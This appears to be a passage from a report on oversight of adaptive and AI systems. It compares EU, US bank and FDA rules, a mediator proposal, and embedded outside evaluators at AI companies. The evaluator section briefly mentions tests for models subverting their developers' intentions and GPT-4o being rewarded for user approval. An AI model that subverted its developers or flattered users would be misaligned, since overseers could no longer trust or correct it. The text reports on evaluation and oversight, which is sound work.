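The AI Act covers many industries, but its main duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to a legal summary in the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, the provider determines suitable human oversight measures and either builds them into the system or describes them in its instructions. The deployer then assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who may be employees or outsiders. They must be able to intervene while the system is in use, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output.

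This goes further than the American texts in giving someone near the system the power to stop it. A deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market.

Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the act's requirements. A change that nobody foresaw in the original assessment requires a new assessment if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 makes an exception, similar to the FDA's, for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't require another.

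These duties concern model fidelity and part of goal validation. Providers must look for risks to health, safety and rights, even if the system achieves its stated purpose perfectly. This covers what Autili and colleagues call hard ethics, the fixed legal limits. Preferences within those limits get less protection. For example, if residents come to dislike a lawful drone route, the act gives them no general right to a new one.

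It will be some time before anyone can judge how well this works. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

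### How the rules compare

| | US bank guidance | FDA change control plans | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal validation | Partly, through purpose and relevance | When the intended use is set or changed | Partly, through risks to health, safety and rights |
| Model fidelity check | Yes, as unenforceable guidance | Yes, for every planned change | Yes, throughout the system's life |
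| What triggers a new review | Poor results, changed conditions or a new use | A significant change outside the plan | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| Who can halt use | Each bank decides | The manufacturer, the hospital, or the FDA by recall | The overseer, deployer, provider or national authority |

The strictest controls apply when someone changes the system. This makes sense for a medical device, where an untested update could injure patients. But a goal can become outdated while the system stays the same. The bank guidance comes closest to covering this case, since new activities and clients can count as reasons for another review.

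DeltaIoT and many of the systems in the industry survey, such as software that adds cloud servers, would probably fall outside all three sets of rules. Their owners have to create the authority for a review themselves. They could borrow effective challenge from the banks, written limits on retraining from the FDA, and a named person with a stop button from the AI Act.

### Mediators and third-party auditors

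*Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the people affected a more permanent role by placing two pieces of software, a connector and a mediator, between a person and the system. The connector belongs to the person, stores their preferences and negotiates on their behalf. The mediator checks that the result is lawful and looks for a compromise between different people's preferences and the system's requirements. A neutral third party, such as a state-authorised body, audits them all.

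Their example is a robot that registers patients and takes their vital signs in an emergency department. A patient who feels able to wait could tell their connector that they are willing to give up their place to an older person with a similar or lower priority. The mediator would check that the swap was allowed and look for someone who would benefit. Clinicians would have connectors too, for example to state their views on overtime. An ethics committee would be the auditor.

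This could reveal changed wishes much sooner than a quarterly interview. A guard with a connector could report a missed alarm the next morning, and the system would have to respond. The arrangement also spreads authority, because the objective owner no longer decides alone which preferences count.

But this arrangement relies heavily on the auditor, because Boltz and colleagues want people and systems to be able to respond to changes without formal approvals. An audit may be the first time anyone independent examines a compromise. A connector's record of someone's preferences can also go out of date. The connector is supposed to detect this and ask the person, which adds another model for somebody to check.

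The paper presents a vision and reports no working version. Its open problems include who would own and run the connectors, how much delay the negotiations would add, how people might abuse the system, and how auditors could get adequate access to each part. If negotiation fails, the paper proposes reducing the system's role or blocking it altogether. An emergency department would then need enough nurses to register patients by hand.

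### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies are experimenting with outside review in a different way. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

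Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

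- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These questions concern whether the models do what OpenAI wants, much like a model fidelity check. None of Apollo's four claims addresses whether OpenAI wants the right things. The GPT-4o case suggests that this deserves attention too, because the company chose to reward users' immediate approval. An evaluator who can read internal discussions might notice such a choice, but would need a mandate to question it.

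Evaluators also only advise. A standards expert told NPR that their results feed into a cycle of tests and fixes before the developer chooses whether to release a model. An evaluator's main power is therefore to publish its findings, which can embarrass a company but still leaves the company to decide whether to stop a release.

### Access

Critics of outside review point out that a company can control what the reviewers see. In OpenAI's agreements, access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with researchers. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

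Companies have legitimate reasons for some limits, since a leaked model or security weakness could do serious harm. Apollo's terms are a reasonable compromise. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and must say which questions it couldn't assess.

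Conversations with staff are harder to protect. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Staff also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly or to the press that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators.

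Better access also can't make up for weak methods. Researchers told NPR that evaluators can often learn little from test results about behaviour outside the tested settings, and that this problem gets worse as they move from testing single models to testing groups of interacting agents. An embedded evaluator can partly reduce this problem by examining records of real use.

### Independence

Outside reviewers may not be independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that an assessor may come to depend on one company's contracts, hold shares in it or hope for a job there. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial audits that found such incentives systematically favour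 management.

Accenture's appointment raises the same concern. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding and access are unsettled, and Tom's Guide reports that the company is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

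A reply to this objection is that inspectors can serve an industry well even when the industry pays them. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German TÜV inspection associations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The insurance was probably important, because an insurer loses money when it misses a fault. An AI evaluator paid by the day has no such incentive. Inspectors also knew fairly well what a dangerous boiler looked like, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to test.

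Internal reviewers are tied even more closely to the company, which pays their salaries and decides their promotions. The OCC suggested judging independence by actions and outcomes as well as by the organisation chart. A university could do this by counting how often its checker's findings led to a change in DeltaIoT's goals or models. A checker whose many findings changed nothing lacks influence, and one who has found nothing in five years may lack independence or skill.

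### Cost

Six people for four months is two person-years of work, which OpenAI can easily afford but the operator of a campus sensor network can't. Reviewers are also scarce, and most of them work for small non-profit organisations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable way to pay for their work.

For smaller systems, the earlier cost formula can be used to estimate roughly when an external reviewer is worth the cost. Suppose the internal checker's reviews take 4 person-days and detect half of all harmful drift, as before, while an external reviewer detects 80%. Each external review could then take up to 8 person-days without raising the total cost, with reviews about every 17 weeks instead of every 8.

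The 80% is only an assumption, and an outsider might do worse than an insider at validating goals. Someone who has worked on the campus for ten years may hear about the missed alarms over lunch, while a visitor has to know whom to interview.

Internal and external reviewers can therefore do different jobs. Banks already divide the work in a similar way. Validators test the models, and under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal auditors judge whether the validation is rigorous but don't repeat it. The university's own checker could review DeltaIoT every quarter, and an outsider could spend two days a year reading the log, interviewing a few guards and asking why the head of campus services had rejected any of the checker's findings. Two universities with similar networks could lend each other their checkers for little more than the cost of travel.
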